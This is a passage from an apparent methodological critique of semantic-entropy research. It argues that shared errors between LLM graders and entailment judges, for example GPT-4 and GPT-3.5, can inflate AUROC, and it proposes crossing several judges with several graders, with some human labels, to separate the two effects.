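All of these AUROCs depend on labels for which answers are correct, and assigning those labels often means judging whether two answers mean the same thing. Farquhar and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether the model's answer means the same as the reference answer. Their entailment judge, GPT-3.5, is a different model, but it comes from the same developer and does a closely related task. If the two models make the same mistakes, AUROC will be too high.

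Suppose a model answers 100 questions correctly and consistently, but the judge wrongly splits its answers to ten of them into separate clusters, perhaps because some samples include a detail that others omit. If the grader wrongly rejects the model's answers to the same ten questions, AUROC is 1, and the score appears to detect every error even though the model made none. If the grader instead rejects the answers to ten questions at random, the expected AUROC is 0.5.

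The BSkyB false alarm shows how this could happen. The reference answer gives only the year, so a grader as strict about detail as the judge would mark the model's full date wrong, and the false alarm would count as a success.

Farquhar and colleagues checked GPT-4's grades against human ones and found it the best of the graders they tried. This limits the problem, because a grader that makes few errors can share only a few with the entailment judge. But overall accuracy doesn't show whether the remaining errors fall on the same questions as the judge's.

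Grading without a language model doesn't remove the difficulty. *Anchor and Check* graded short answers against each dataset's list of accepted wordings. A right answer in an unlisted wording may be marked wrong, and exact matching tends to put the same unusual wording in a separate cluster. Exact matching would then appear to have detected an error, and this apparent success would disappear once the classifier merged the wordings. This could explain part of the drop in AUROC after the exchange.

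In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Qwen2.5-32B graded the training answers and Llama-3.1-70B graded the test answers. Using different graders keeps the encoder from scoring better by learning one grader's quirks. But both graders judged whether an answer matched a reference, so the encoder, unlike DeBERTa, was trained on roughly the same standard that the test applied.

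The paper also repeated its analysis using the majority grade among the 20 sampled answers as the label, instead of the grade of one main answer. Its gain for semantic entropy grew from 0.116 to 0.135, and the original and new versions kept the same order. The direction of the result therefore doesn't depend on which of these two labels is used. It might still depend on what counts as a right answer, because the same model graded the answers both times.

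Separating the judge's effect from the grader's would require several judges to score the same answers and several graders to mark them, with every judge paired with every grader. If each judge did best with the grader most like it, shared errors would be the likely cause. People would still have to label some of the answers, because models that agree on how much detail matters can all make the same mistakes.
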